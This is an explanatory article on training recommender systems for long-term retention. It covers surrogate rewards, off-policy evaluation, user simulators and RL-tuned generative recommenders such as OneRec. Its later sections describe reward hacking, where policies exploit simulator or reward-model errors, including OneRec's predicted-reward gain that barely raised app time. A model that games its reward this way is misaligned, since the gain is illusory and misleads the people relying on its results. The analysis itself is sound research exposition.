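Most of RLUR's gains came between days 80 and 100, so a test of a few weeks would have missed them. Cai and colleagues do not explain the sudden rise. In general, early results can mislead because a new algorithm gradually changes who uses the service, as Ma (2024) points out in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*. Suppose 100 heavy users watch for 60 minutes a day and 100 casual users for 10, an average of 35. If a new algorithm keeps 50 more casual users over several months, a first-week test would not show the effect, but the average would eventually fall to 30,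 even though total viewing had risen and nobody was watching less.

Long gaps also make it harder to put together training data. Q-learning needs to know the state that followed each action, but a user may not see the same video-maker again for weeks. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kuaishou's logs store a limited number of events, so only 47% of interactions could be matched with the next one between the same user and video-maker. The researchers trained a model to predict the missing state instead. Under some assumptions, the resulting error in the value estimates is at most proportional to the model's largest error divided by (1 − γ)². This multiplies the model's error by 100 when γ = 0.9, and by more as γ increases, so looking further ahead requires much better predictions to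 keep the same bound.

### Rewarding an early sign of a late outcome

A platform can avoid much of the wait by rewarding an early behaviour that predicts retention. Medical researchers do something similar when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates to estimate a treatment's long-term effect sooner and more precisely. Maystre and colleagues note that this approach resembles using a value function in RL, which also stands in for rewards that have not arrived yet.

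A behaviour that predicts return visits is not necessarily safe to optimise, because it may not cause them. People who save many recipes may come back often because they like cooking. If so, a larger save button would produce more saves without giving anyone a new reason to return.

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for signals that could stand in for long-term user experience on a Google platform with billions of users. They followed 2 million infrequent visitors. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors, and in a longer sample the change took about 15 weeks on average. Those who became frequent visitors gradually watched or read about more topics, but also concentrated more on a few favourites. The share of topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15% to 47%.

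The team then trained a model to predict, from behaviour in the first four weeks, who would become a frequent visitor. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, the model scored the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 57–63% among people who had consumed similar numbers of items, so some of the predictive power came from how active people were. The two most consistent predictors were the variety of topics and the time between visits to the home page.

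Wang, Sharma and colleagues used each predictor to change the reward in a REINFORCE recommender. For variety, they multiplied the original reward by

exp[5 × (D_after − D_before)]

where D is the entropy of the user's topics over two weeks, a measure that rises when there are more topics or when they are more evenly balanced. Take a user who has watched eight cooking videos and two football videos. Another cooking video would have its reward multiplied by 0.88, another football video by 1.5 and a first video about gardening by 3.7. The bonus applies only if the user watches the video, so the system gains nothing by showing topics that nobody wants.

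The other version multiplied the reward by 11 if the user soon came back to the home page and found something worth watching or reading. In live tests, both versions increased measures of how often people visited, and the effect of the variety reward grew during the experiment. With the home-page reward, most of the gain came from people who had visited rarely. The results appear only as graphs, and the long-term measure in the variety test was a proxy. But because the tests were randomised, they are much stronger evidence for using these surrogates than the prediction model is.

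### Pinterest's downstream rewards

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranker at Pinterest, where users browse and save images called Pins. The ranker favours Pins that people are likely to save and look at again. In a larger study, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues screened hundreds of possible signals before choosing which to reward.

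The team picked a "pivot day" for each user in the sample. The user had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before it. The screening model used behaviour on the pivot day to predict whether the user would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of users were. Given one user who did this and one who did not, the model rated the first as more likely to do so 65–70% of the time.

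The team compared the pivot day with the user's earlier behaviour in two ways. First, they placed each measure within the user's own past range. Second, they divided the number of actions by the number of Pins that appeared on the screen, then subtracted the user's normal rate. For example, if someone usually sees 100 Pins a day and clicks on 4, but on the pivot day sees 300 and clicks on 9, their clicks more than double while their click rate falls from 4% to 3%.

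When the team used raw totals, clicks and light engagement across many topics predicted a lasting return, but both predicted the opposite once the team controlled for exposure. People who see more Pins do more of almost everything, so raw totals partly measure how long they browsed. Saves, deep engagement across topics and moving from one Pin to related ones predicted a lasting return under both methods.

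Long browsing sessions could explain the change of sign, even if clicking doesn't put people off. They increase the number of Pins seen, which lowers the click rate, and they may also make a later return more likely. The signals that stayed positive are more convincing because they did so despite this effect.

The team also found that people who saved and opened a Pin on the home feed went on to view a further 7.8 pages of Pins on average, against 4.45 for those who had only reached the feed. People also returned sooner after longer sessions, with a median gap about 2.7 hours shorter for sessions above a 20-minute cut-off than for those below it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues suggest that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, then faster returns and higher retention, but they describe the evidence as observational rather than causal. For example, someone planning a new kitchen may save Pins,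 browse for an hour and come back that evening because of the kitchen, whatever Pinterest recommends.

The screening led to three families of rewards:

- The deeper-session reward adds up later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session, with a discount for those that come further from the recommendation.
- The negative reward penalises Pins that people open and close again almost at once, without any useful action afterwards.
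- The new-interest reward goes to Pins that a user engages with although they differ from all of the user's known interests.

None of these requires an RL policy. For the first two, Pinterest added predictions of the reward to its existing ranker and searched for weights that improved retention without reducing immediate engagement. For the third, it doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. The home-feed tests used 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks and gave these statistically significant changes:

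| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, less active users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, less active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Negative reward | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one action, such as searching, saving or opening a Pin, which is an easy standard to meet. The deeper-session reward also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. With the new-interest reward, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Similar rewards increased successful sessions by 0.15% on related-Pin pages and by 0.14% through notifications.

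The figures for the negative reward come from Pinterest's second attempt. The first penalised any Pin that a user closed within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users. The new ranking also drew activity away from other parts of the app. Analysing the groups separately, the team found that one second was a good cut-off for core users, but that less active users often went on to do something useful after looking at a Pin for only half a second, so some of their successful visits had been counted as failures.

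The second version used a half-second limit for less active users and new ranking weights. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose, hides and reports fell, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups. If Pinterest had relied on the early average, it would have kept a change that was driving away the users it most wanted to retain.

### Learning the reward by comparing histories

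Google and Pinterest each had to decide which behaviours to reward. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, try to learn the reward from comparisons of whole user histories. In one history a person might visit more and more often, and in another the same person or someone else might gradually stop coming. A "teacher" says which is better. A neural network then learns a reward for each step so that the better history has the higher total. If the totals are A and B, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

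exp(A) / [exp(A) + exp(B)]

If the rewards in two histories total 12 and 10, the probability that the first is preferred is 88%. Training on thousands of comparisons raises the rewards for the kinds of steps that appear more often in the improving histories. The policy therefore gets a reward at every step, even though the teacher judged only whole histories. But a high reward doesn't show that a step caused the improvement, because the step may only have accompanied it.

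The team collected months of data from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform and compared 20,000 pairs of histories, each 100 requests long. Although the method's name refers to human preferences, a computer script made the comparisons in the experiments. It scored every session by its length and how soon the user returned, relative to that user's average, and chose the history with the higher total.

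In offline tests, PrefRec scored 21% higher than the best alternative on session length and 55% higher on visit frequency. The tests used the same scores as the script, but on other users' data, and Xue and colleagues ran no live experiment. The results show that the method can turn judgements of long histories into a useful training signal, but not that it captures anything about satisfaction that the engagement scores miss. To show that, people would have to judge the histories using more information than how often someone opened the app.

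### Spotify's forecasts from the first few days

Spotify kept the late outcome as its goal and found ways to predict it. Maystre and colleagues assumed that a recommendation mainly affects the long term by starting a habit with one particular podcast. They could then ignore most of what else the user does in the app, and estimated that this reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. For a podcast that is new to the user, the score is

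chance that the user tries it × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

A podcast that 10% of people try and then play on two days scores 0.2 (0.10 × 2). One that 6% try and then play on five days scores 0.3 (0.06 × 5), so it ranks higher. In one A/B test, ranking podcasts this way increased listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users affected.

This approach was weak for new podcasts, since Spotify had to wait 60 days to see whether people kept listening. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses the evidence as it arrives. Its model learns from older podcasts how listening on each of the 60 days relates to listening on the others. For a new podcast, it starts with a typical pattern and revises its forecast every day. If people who found the podcast last week are coming back more often than usual, the forecast rises long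 before the 60 days are over. The model also tracks the uncertainty in its forecast, which Thompson sampling can use to explore.

A single early measure did not work nearly as well. In simulations based on 8.77 million records of people discovering a podcast, the team tested a version that used only whether listeners returned the next day. It kept making poor choices however long it ran. The version with daily forecasts did almost as well as a hypothetical one given the 60-day result immediately, but without what the model had learned from older podcasts, it was about as slow as waiting for the 60-day result.

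In a two-month live test, 60-day listening per recommendation seen was more than 50% higher than with the previous system for recently released podcasts. Across all podcasts on the shelf tested, days of listening rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, while slightly fewer people tried something new. The app always showed the podcasts with the highest scores and did not deliberately explore, so the gains come from better forecasts rather than from Thompson sampling. The test measured listening only to the recommended podcasts, so some of the extra listening may have replaced other listening. Kuaishou measured use of the whole app, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.

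### Does retention measure satisfaction or habit?

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of user satisfaction. It is probably a better measure than watch time, because dissatisfied people can switch to other apps, and someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail may be less likely to return. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model that separates a person's considered judgement from their impulses. A long session can mean that someone values the content, or that each new item tempts them to continue after they wanted to stop. In the model, people decide whether to use the platform at all through considered judgement, so a return visit is more informative than another hour of watching.

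Some evidence from live testing also links satisfaction and retention. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender trained to take account of questionnaire answers. In a seven-day test, satisfaction, viewing time and seven-day retention all increased. This suggests that satisfying people helps to bring them back, but a system trained to increase retention may do so in other ways.

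But people can also open an app on impulse. Someone who opens it at every red light has a very short return time, and RLUR would count each visit as a success. Its live results are consistent with this. The percentage increase in app opens was more than eight times the increase in next-day retention, so much of the gain probably came from people who would have returned the next day anyway and now opened the app more often. A later section covers the evidence on compulsive use.

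Spotify set out to create listening habits, and such habits can be good for the people who form them. Someone who looks forward to a podcast every Thursday may be glad of the recommendation that started the habit. Whether a habit is good for someone depends on whether they would endorse it if asked, and a log of visits does not record that.

Surveys could help, but the effects are very small. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop of industry and academic experts, finds strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases retention, and that surveys and measures of quality can increase it further. Changes in ranking seldom have a large enough effect to alter people's overall satisfaction or well-being. Perhaps retention and satisfaction are only weakly related, or the surveys were too small to detect the change. If 60% of users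 were satisfied and a new policy raised that figure by a relative 0.053%, matching RLUR's gain in next-day retention, a platform would need about 38 million survey answers from each group to detect the increase reliably.

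## Testing a policy before users see it

A live experiment that can detect effects this small takes weeks and millions of users, some of whom get worse recommendations while it runs. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual response as a funnel, in which platforms use quick offline estimates to discard most candidate policies and run live tests only on the few that remain. If an estimate is wrong, the platform may waste a live test on a poor policy or discard a better one without testing it live.

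### Why a log cannot be replayed

Testing a new recommendation policy on old logs is harder than testing a spam filter on old emails. An email is spam whatever the filter does with it, but a recommendation log records only how users responded to what the old system showed. If the old system showed a cooking video and the new policy would have shown a football video, the log doesn't include the user's response to football. The problem grows as a session goes on, because watching the football video would have left the user in a different state, and the new policy might never have produced the rest of the recorded session.

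Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy, β, to estimate how well a new policy, π, would do. The three main estimators are simplest for single recommendations. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for two of them, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, and Matveev and colleagues describe the third, the direct method. The logged data consist of n records, each with a state s, an item a and a reward r.

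Importance sampling multiplies each reward by the same weight that corrects training, w = π(a | s)/β(a | s), and takes the average:

V(IS) = (1/n) Σ w r

The direct method ignores the recorded rewards at this stage. It uses a learned model of users, r̂(s, a), to predict the response to every item that the new policy might show:

V(DM) = (1/n) Σ Σₐ π(a | s) r̂(s, a)

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's answer and corrects it with the errors that the model makes on the log:

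V(DR) = V(DM) + (1/n) Σ w [r − r̂(s, a)]

Suppose a site has two videos, A and B. The old system showed A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. The new policy would reverse the proportions, so its true value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. Importance sampling weights each record of A by 0.25 and each record of B by 4, which also gives 0.74. If the user model is right about A but wrongly predicts 0.6 for B, the direct method gives only 0.58. The doubly robust estimator adds the weighted prediction error for B, 0.2 × 4 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.16, for a total of 0.74.

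The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the old system's probabilities or the user model is correct. Importance sampling requires those probabilities to be correct and the old system to have had some chance of showing everything the new policy would show.

### Why long sessions are harder

Each reward in a session has a weight equal to the product of the ratios for all the recommendations up to that point. Suppose the old system chose between two genres at random, and the new policy always picks jazz. Each jazz track has a ratio of 2 and every other track has a ratio of 0. After ten tracks, only one session in 1,024 is all jazz, and it has a weight of 1,024. In a log of a million sessions, fewer than a thousand therefore count towards the estimate of the tenth reward. The estimate is right on average, but a few unusual listeners can change it a lot.

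The doubly robust estimator also extends to sessions. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates

V(DR, t) = V̂(s) + w [r + γ V(DR, t+1) − Q̂(s, a)]

where V̂ and Q̂ are the user model's estimates of long-run value under the new policy. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so a good model leaves them less to amplify. With rare responses the gain can be small. If one recommendation in 1,000 gets a click, even a perfect model predicts 0.001, and a record with a click still has an error of 0.999. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, left the doubly robust method out of their comparison of estimators partly because they expected it to do little better than importance sampling in such cases.

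### The Yambda-5B study

In a recent example, Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender on Yambda-5B but had no live test, so they relied heavily on these estimators. Their policy is a two-tower model, the common design with one network for users and another for items.

The team first trained a model of this design to predict which track the old system had recommended next. They used this model as their estimate of the behaviour policy and as the starting point for three new policies. One continued to predict the next recommended track. Another learned only from tracks that people had liked or heard in full. The third used REINFORCE to maximise the discounted reward over a session, which the team defined as an unbroken run of recommended tracks. All three had the same data, training time and computing power.

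For REINFORCE, each importance weight was the product of the ratios for the current track and up to nine later ones, whereas YouTube's system used only the current ratio. The doubly robust estimate was 0.625 with one ratio, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen. Without weights it was 0.613, lower than for the better supervised method, which learned from liked or completed tracks. RL's whole advantage over that method therefore came from the weights.

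To grade the policies, the team trained another transformer as a user feedback model. It predicts whether a listener will like a track and how much of it they will hear. The policy picks a track, the model predicts the response, both are added to the history, and the process repeats. The model's predictions of the share of a track heard were off by 0.18 on average. It was much better than chance at identifying likes, but far from reliable.

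The table gives results on the final week of data, which the team kept out of training. Logged sessions had an average return of 0.586. The last column is recall, the share of logged recommendations that the policy ranked in its top 100.

| What the policy learned | Importance sampling | Direct method | Doubly robust | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the next recommended track | 1.31 | 0.528 | 0.605 | 31.5% |
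| To predict liked or completed tracks | 1.33 | 0.538 | 0.618 | 30.3% |
| To maximise session reward (REINFORCE) | 1.47 | 0.540 | 0.631 | 30.9% |

REINFORCE has the highest value on all three estimators. It leads the better supervised policy by 2.0% on the doubly robust estimate but by only 0.2% on the direct method, and the team published no margins of error.

The importance-sampling figures can't be right. The policy that predicts the next recommended track is meant to imitate the old system, so its value should be near 0.586, not 1.31. Matveev and colleagues attribute the error to the cap on the weights and their imperfect estimate of the old system's probabilities. But rewards here are never negative, so a cap can only lower the result. The imperfect estimate is the more likely cause. If it gives too little probability to the tracks the old system played, the weights come out too large.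 True weights average 1, so checking their average is a simple way to detect this problem.

The doubly robust estimate uses the same doubtful weights, though only on the user model's errors. For the imitating policy it is about 3% above the logged average, which is more than REINFORCE's 2% lead. The ranking could still be correct, because errors that affect all the policies equally cancel out when we compare them. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, make use of this fact. For estimates A and B from the same log,

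Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the estimates for two policies each have a standard deviation of 3 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 4.2 if their errors were independent. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) shows that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation does, because it measures the two algorithms on separate groups, whose errors don't cancel in this way. An error that favours one policy doesn't cancel in offline evaluation either. REINFORCE trained with the same estimate of the old system that was later used in its evaluation, so it may have learned to favour tracks whose probabilities that estimate had set too low.

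Recall doesn't show which policy is better either. It measures how well a policy reproduces the old system's choices, and a better policy would sometimes make different ones. Each of the two supervised policies had the highest recall on the kind of track it was trained to predict. REINFORCE had the lowest recall on liked or completed tracks, but that would be evidence against it only if the old system had already found the best music for every user.

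The study's last experiment also used the feedback model to choose recommendations. Before each track, the system generated several eight-track continuations, scored them with the feedback model and played the first track of the highest-scoring one. Generating more continuations raised the estimated returns for every policy, and the policy trained on liked or completed tracks slightly overtook REINFORCE. However, the experiment used the same model to choose the tracks and evaluate them. Suppose 16 continuations are equally good and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring continuation will look about 0.18 better than it is, and evaluating it with the same model will reproduce that error. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment is not independent evidence of better recommendations. They plan to compare their offline measures with A/B tests on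 a short-video platform.

### Simulated users

A simulator takes the direct method further by providing artificial users that a policy can interact with indefinitely. In RecSim, which Google researchers released in 2019, the experimenter writes the rules for what users like, how they choose and how their interests change. KuaiSim (2023) instead learns from Kuaishou's logs how people respond to videos and when they come back.

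*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule-based simulator. Each session begins with a new user with random levels of interest in a few topics. The policy shows a slate, and the simulator draws clicks at random, with higher probabilities for items that match the user's interests and for items near the top. It can then move the user's interests towards what they clicked, or make them temporarily bored with a topic. This repeats until the session ends. Researchers can switch boredom off and run the same test again, which would be impossible with real people. Deffayet and colleagues say they aren't trying to build a realistic human mind, and that success in a simulator doesn't guarantee success on a live platform.

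Responses to randomly chosen videos can help check simulators that learn from logs. For the KuaiRand dataset, Gao and colleagues recorded how users responded to videos inserted at random, so a user model that merely repeats the old recommender's biases should predict those responses badly. The data are less useful for evaluating a whole policy. If a policy picks one of the 7,583 videos in the pool for each user, only about 156 of the 1.19 million random insertions would match its choices. The app also inserted the random videos one at a time into lists chosen by its normal recommender, so the data contain little evidence about what happens after a long run of unusual recommendations.

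Training can push a policy towards the situations where a simulator is wrong. A simulator built from logs in which nobody saw more than three football videos in a row has no evidence of how people react to the thirtieth, and might predict that they will enjoy it as much as the third. A policy that tries millions of sequences would find this error and recommend football endlessly. Its score in the simulator would rise while real users left. Google's topic-suggesting language model exploited its reward model in a similar way. Testing the policy on a second simulator helps only if that simulator doesn't make the same mistakes, and two models trained on the same log often make the same ones.

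Language models now play the users in some simulators. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on records of human shopping sessions and had it compare people's choices with alternatives. They warn that it may still behave unrealistically in situations that people rarely reach.

### How often offline results match live ones

The best way to judge an offline method is to test how well it predicts the results of past A/B tests. Gilotte and colleagues did this with 39 tests at the advertising company Criteo, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. Each action was a whole ranking of products, so a single recommendation could have an enormous weight. In one test, the noise was acceptable only when the cap on weights was below about 100, but the researchers could guarantee a small bias only when it was above 10²³.

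They therefore tried to estimate what the cap had removed, most simply by dividing by the average capped weight. This can mislead when a policy affects some users more than others. In their example, the 10% of customers who are registered bring in a reward of 10 each, and the rest bring in 1. A new policy raises the reward from each registered customer to 12, so the true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the corrected estimate is 1.8, and the improvement looks like a loss. Correcting separately for groups of similar users, or for each user and context, reduces this problem.

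| Correction for the cap | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 64% |
| One for all users | 0.24 | 33% |
| One for each group | 0.36 | 28% |
| One for each context | 0.49 | 16% |

These figures are imprecise because they come from 39 tests, but the best method is clearly more useful than the uncorrected one. Still, only 56% of the best method's decisions were correct by the team's measure of precision, which is good enough for choosing candidates for a live test but not for replacing the test.

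Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, examined discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a common measure of ranking quality. A policy earns credit for each item that users responded to, and more credit if it ranks the item where people are likely to see it. Researchers often divide each user's score by the best possible score for that user, but this can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose one user values item A at 1 and item B at 0, and another values them at 1 and 2.5. Always showing B earns an average reward of 1.25, compared with 1 for always showing A. After the division, always showing A averages 0.7 and always showing B averages 0.5.

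In a week-long live experiment with more than 40 million users, the new policy's daily DCG had a correlation of 0.91 with the daily number of likes and similar responses in the main feed, while its normalised DCG had a correlation of −0.80. DCG's correlation with whether people watched videos to the end was only 0.17. These correlations show how well a measure tracks daily changes in one policy's performance, which is easier than telling two policies apart. When Jeunen and colleagues compared an old policy with a better one, both versions of DCG ranked the better one higher.

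Offline tests can also rank models wrongly. *ZoRRO* (2026) reports that a news recommender tested at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet beat an older model called NRMS offline, but NRMS had the highest click rate in the live test. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) reports that offline replay was more accurate for outcomes the policy controlled more directly. Replay predicted almost exactly how often a policy would call up shopping recommendations. It was less precise about clicks and gave only a rough idea of the trend for whole sessions, and long-term RL targets outcomes that the policy controls even less directly.

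There are fewer such checks for simulated users. Bougie and colleagues compared theirs with 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. The rank correlation between the simulated and real numbers of pages visited was positive, and higher than for earlier simulators. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran one pair of ranking policies through eight simulators and compared the change in click rate with a real A/B test on a large Asian shopping platform. All eight predicted the right direction, but the predicted effect ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real one. The team's own simulator came closest, at 71%. Two large general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the effect, at 158% and 215%. AlignUSER's method, which Zhao and colleagues rebuilt on a smaller language model, predicted only 2% of it. Because the test used a single pair of policies, it can't show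 how often a simulator would choose the wrong one.

Real responses can correct some of these errors. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. A language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers, but adjusting them with human data removed the shortfall. Persson notes that the problem is harder for long-term outcomes.

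### What short A/B tests miss

A policy that passes these checks goes to a live test, often for a week or two. Jeunen and Ustimenko report two 14-day tests on a short-video platform, with 6.4 million and 14.8 million users. Both policies increased the reward they had trained on, but neither had a detectable effect on retention (95% confidence intervals of −0.05% to 0.07% and −0.04% to 0.06%). Both intervals include the 0.053% gain in next-day retention that Kuaishou reported for RLUR, so even a test with millions of users may not distinguish a policy with no effect on retention from one as good as RLUR.

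A short test can also favour a policy that reduces viewing in the long run. Suppose a new policy makes people watch 1% more but causes an extra 0.2% of the remaining users to leave each week. After two weeks, total viewing is still 0.6% above the control group. The gain disappears in the fifth week, and after six months viewing is about 4% lower.

Changes in the users themselves are harder to detect. If a policy slowly narrows people's interests, and people with narrow interests are easier to keep watching, viewing time will rise and the policy will appear to have succeeded. To look for such a change, a platform can give both groups the same recommender when the test ends. If they still behave differently, the earlier policies have probably changed the users, or changed which users stayed. The test has to run long enough for a difference to develop, and the shared recommender must not treat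 the groups differently because of their histories. Platforms can also keep a small group on the old system for months after a launch. But this only shows how the two recommenders' effects differ, and the old one may have been changing its users too.

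## Generative recommenders trained against a reward model

In 2019, YouTube's engineers judged simulated users too unrealistic to train a recommender on, but several large platforms have since moved closer to training on them. They train a transformer to generate recommendations, use a second model to predict how users would respond, and then adjust the transformer with RL to improve the predicted responses. AI companies adjust chatbots in much the same way, with a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten generative recommenders, built for Taobao, Tmall, JD.com, Pinterest and Kuaishou, that engineers have adjusted with RL or a related method.

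### Items as short codes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary with a token for every video on Kuaishou would need billions of entries and would go out of date with every upload. Kuaishou's OneRec therefore gives each video a code of three tokens, called a semantic ID.

The *OneRec Technical Report* describes how the system makes these codes. Neural networks turn a video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames into vectors, and training moves the vectors of videos that appeal to the same people closer together. An algorithm then sorts the vectors into clusters, and the number of the cluster nearest to a video becomes its first token. The algorithm subtracts that cluster's centre from the video's vector, sorts the remainders into new clusters to get the second token, and repeats this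 for the third. The first token represents a broad category, and the later ones make finer distinctions within it.

The probability of recommending a video is the product of three token probabilities:

π(video) = p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂)

If the probabilities of a video's three tokens are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the model has a 1% chance of generating that video. Similar videos share their first tokens, so feedback on one also changes the predictions for others. OneRec produces recommendations with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial codes at each step and ends with 512 candidates.

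### One round of OneRec's training

The transformer first learns to predict the next video in users' logs. Kuaishou's older recommender chose those videos, so at this stage the model mostly learns to imitate it. RL then lets OneRec learn about videos that the older system might never have shown:

1. The current model generates 512 videos for each user in a random 1% sample.
2. A reward model gives each video a "P-Score". This network has learned from logged clicks, long views, likes and other responses, and combines them into one number for that user.
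3. The system calculates each video's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, where r is its P-Score.
4. Training raises the probability of videos with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

This is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The group average replaces the critic in an actor-critic method, so there is no need to train a separate network to estimate the value of the user's state.

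Suppose a group has only four videos, each with a 25% chance, and the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score per video. The advantages add up to zero, so each score changes in proportion to the video's own advantage. If it changes by half the advantage, one update gives:

| Video | Reward | Advantage | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.18 | −0.59 | 12% |
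| B | 0.4 | −0.39 | −0.20 | 18% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| D | 0.9 | +1.57 | +0.78 | 48% |

Video B becomes less likely even if the user would have quite enjoyed it, because the others in its group scored better on average. The size of the differences doesn't matter either. Rewards of 0.47, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.54 would produce the same update, although differences that small may just be errors in the reward model.

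After RL, more than half of the codes OneRec generated belonged to no video, a further and unexpected effect of lowering probabilities. Such codes exist because 8,192 clusters at each level allow about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos. According to the report, lowering the probability of poor candidates concentrates probability on the model's most likely output, which leaves many valid tokens about as unlikely as invalid ones.

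The team added a reward for valid codes. When it applied this reward only to the five most probable of 128 candidates, those five were soon always valid, but validity among the rest rose and then fell. Applying it to five random candidates instead raised overall validity to about 95%, and time spent in the app rose by 0.13%.

### What the live tests measured

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite, a separate version. One group of users saw the generator's own top choices, while another saw videos the reward model picked from the generated candidates. LT7 is the company's measure of seven-day retention.

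| Measure | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| App time, generator's own choices | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| App time, reward model selects | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| LT7, reward model selects | +0.05% | +0.08% |
| App time, reward model selects, compared with fresh recommendations | +0.20% | +0.55% |
| LT7, reward model selects, compared with fresh recommendations | +0.03% | +0.02% |

The report treats changes of 0.1% in app time and 0.01% in LT7 as statistically significant. The last two rows are needed because OneRec replaced only the stored recommendations that Kuaishou serves when its computers are busy. Fresh recommendations from the old system would also have improved on those, and that improvement accounts for more than half of the headline gain in app time.

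Almost all of the gain depended on the reward model selecting from the generator's output at serving time. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that this makes the generator a supplier of candidates again, although its designers meant it to replace the separate stages. RL training contributed less than the headline figures. In a separate comparison, adding P-Score training to OneRec increased app time by 0.26% in the main app and 0.22% in Kuaishou Lite.

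### Why engineers accept a reward model's errors

A simpler reward would be 1 if a generated item matches the one the user chose next, and 0 otherwise. This needs no reward model, but it is very sparse. When Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 16 candidates per user from Amazon product catalogues, the candidates included the item the user chose in 42% of cases at best. In the largest catalogue, with 18,357 products, the figure was 11%, so 89% of the sets of candidates had no reward to learn from. The figure would be far lower on a video platform with billions of items.

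Exact matching also penalises good recommendations, because a log records only one next item when the user might have been just as happy with several others. In the same experiments, RL with this reward improved the top of the list but made the rest worse. On office products, the share of users whose next purchase was among the model's first 500 suggestions fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. An extra training term that preserved the original order of items outside the sampled group reversed most of the drop.

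*From Interests to Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Di and colleagues, 2026) makes the exact-match signal less sparse by having the model first write search queries about the user's interests. A query earns credit if it retrieves the right item, even when the final code is wrong. A reward model makes the signal even less sparse by scoring every candidate, including videos the user has never been shown.

These dense scores risk reward hacking, in which training raises the predicted reward without a matching rise in what it is supposed to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that good average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because optimisation can concentrate on the cases that the reward model overrates most. As with rarely shown items in Q-learning, the highest of 512 scores is likely to be too high, and training on many such groups makes the policy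 generate more of the kinds of video that the reward model overrates.

### Reward hacking in practice

The clearest case of possible reward hacking in the OneRec report comes from an experiment whose only reward was the predicted probability that the user would watch the video. It compared candidates generated by the original model with candidates generated by the policy as it learned. Using the learning policy's candidates raised the predicted reward by 5.6% relative to using the original model's, but raised app time by only 0.04%. The report attributes the difference to slight reward hacking.

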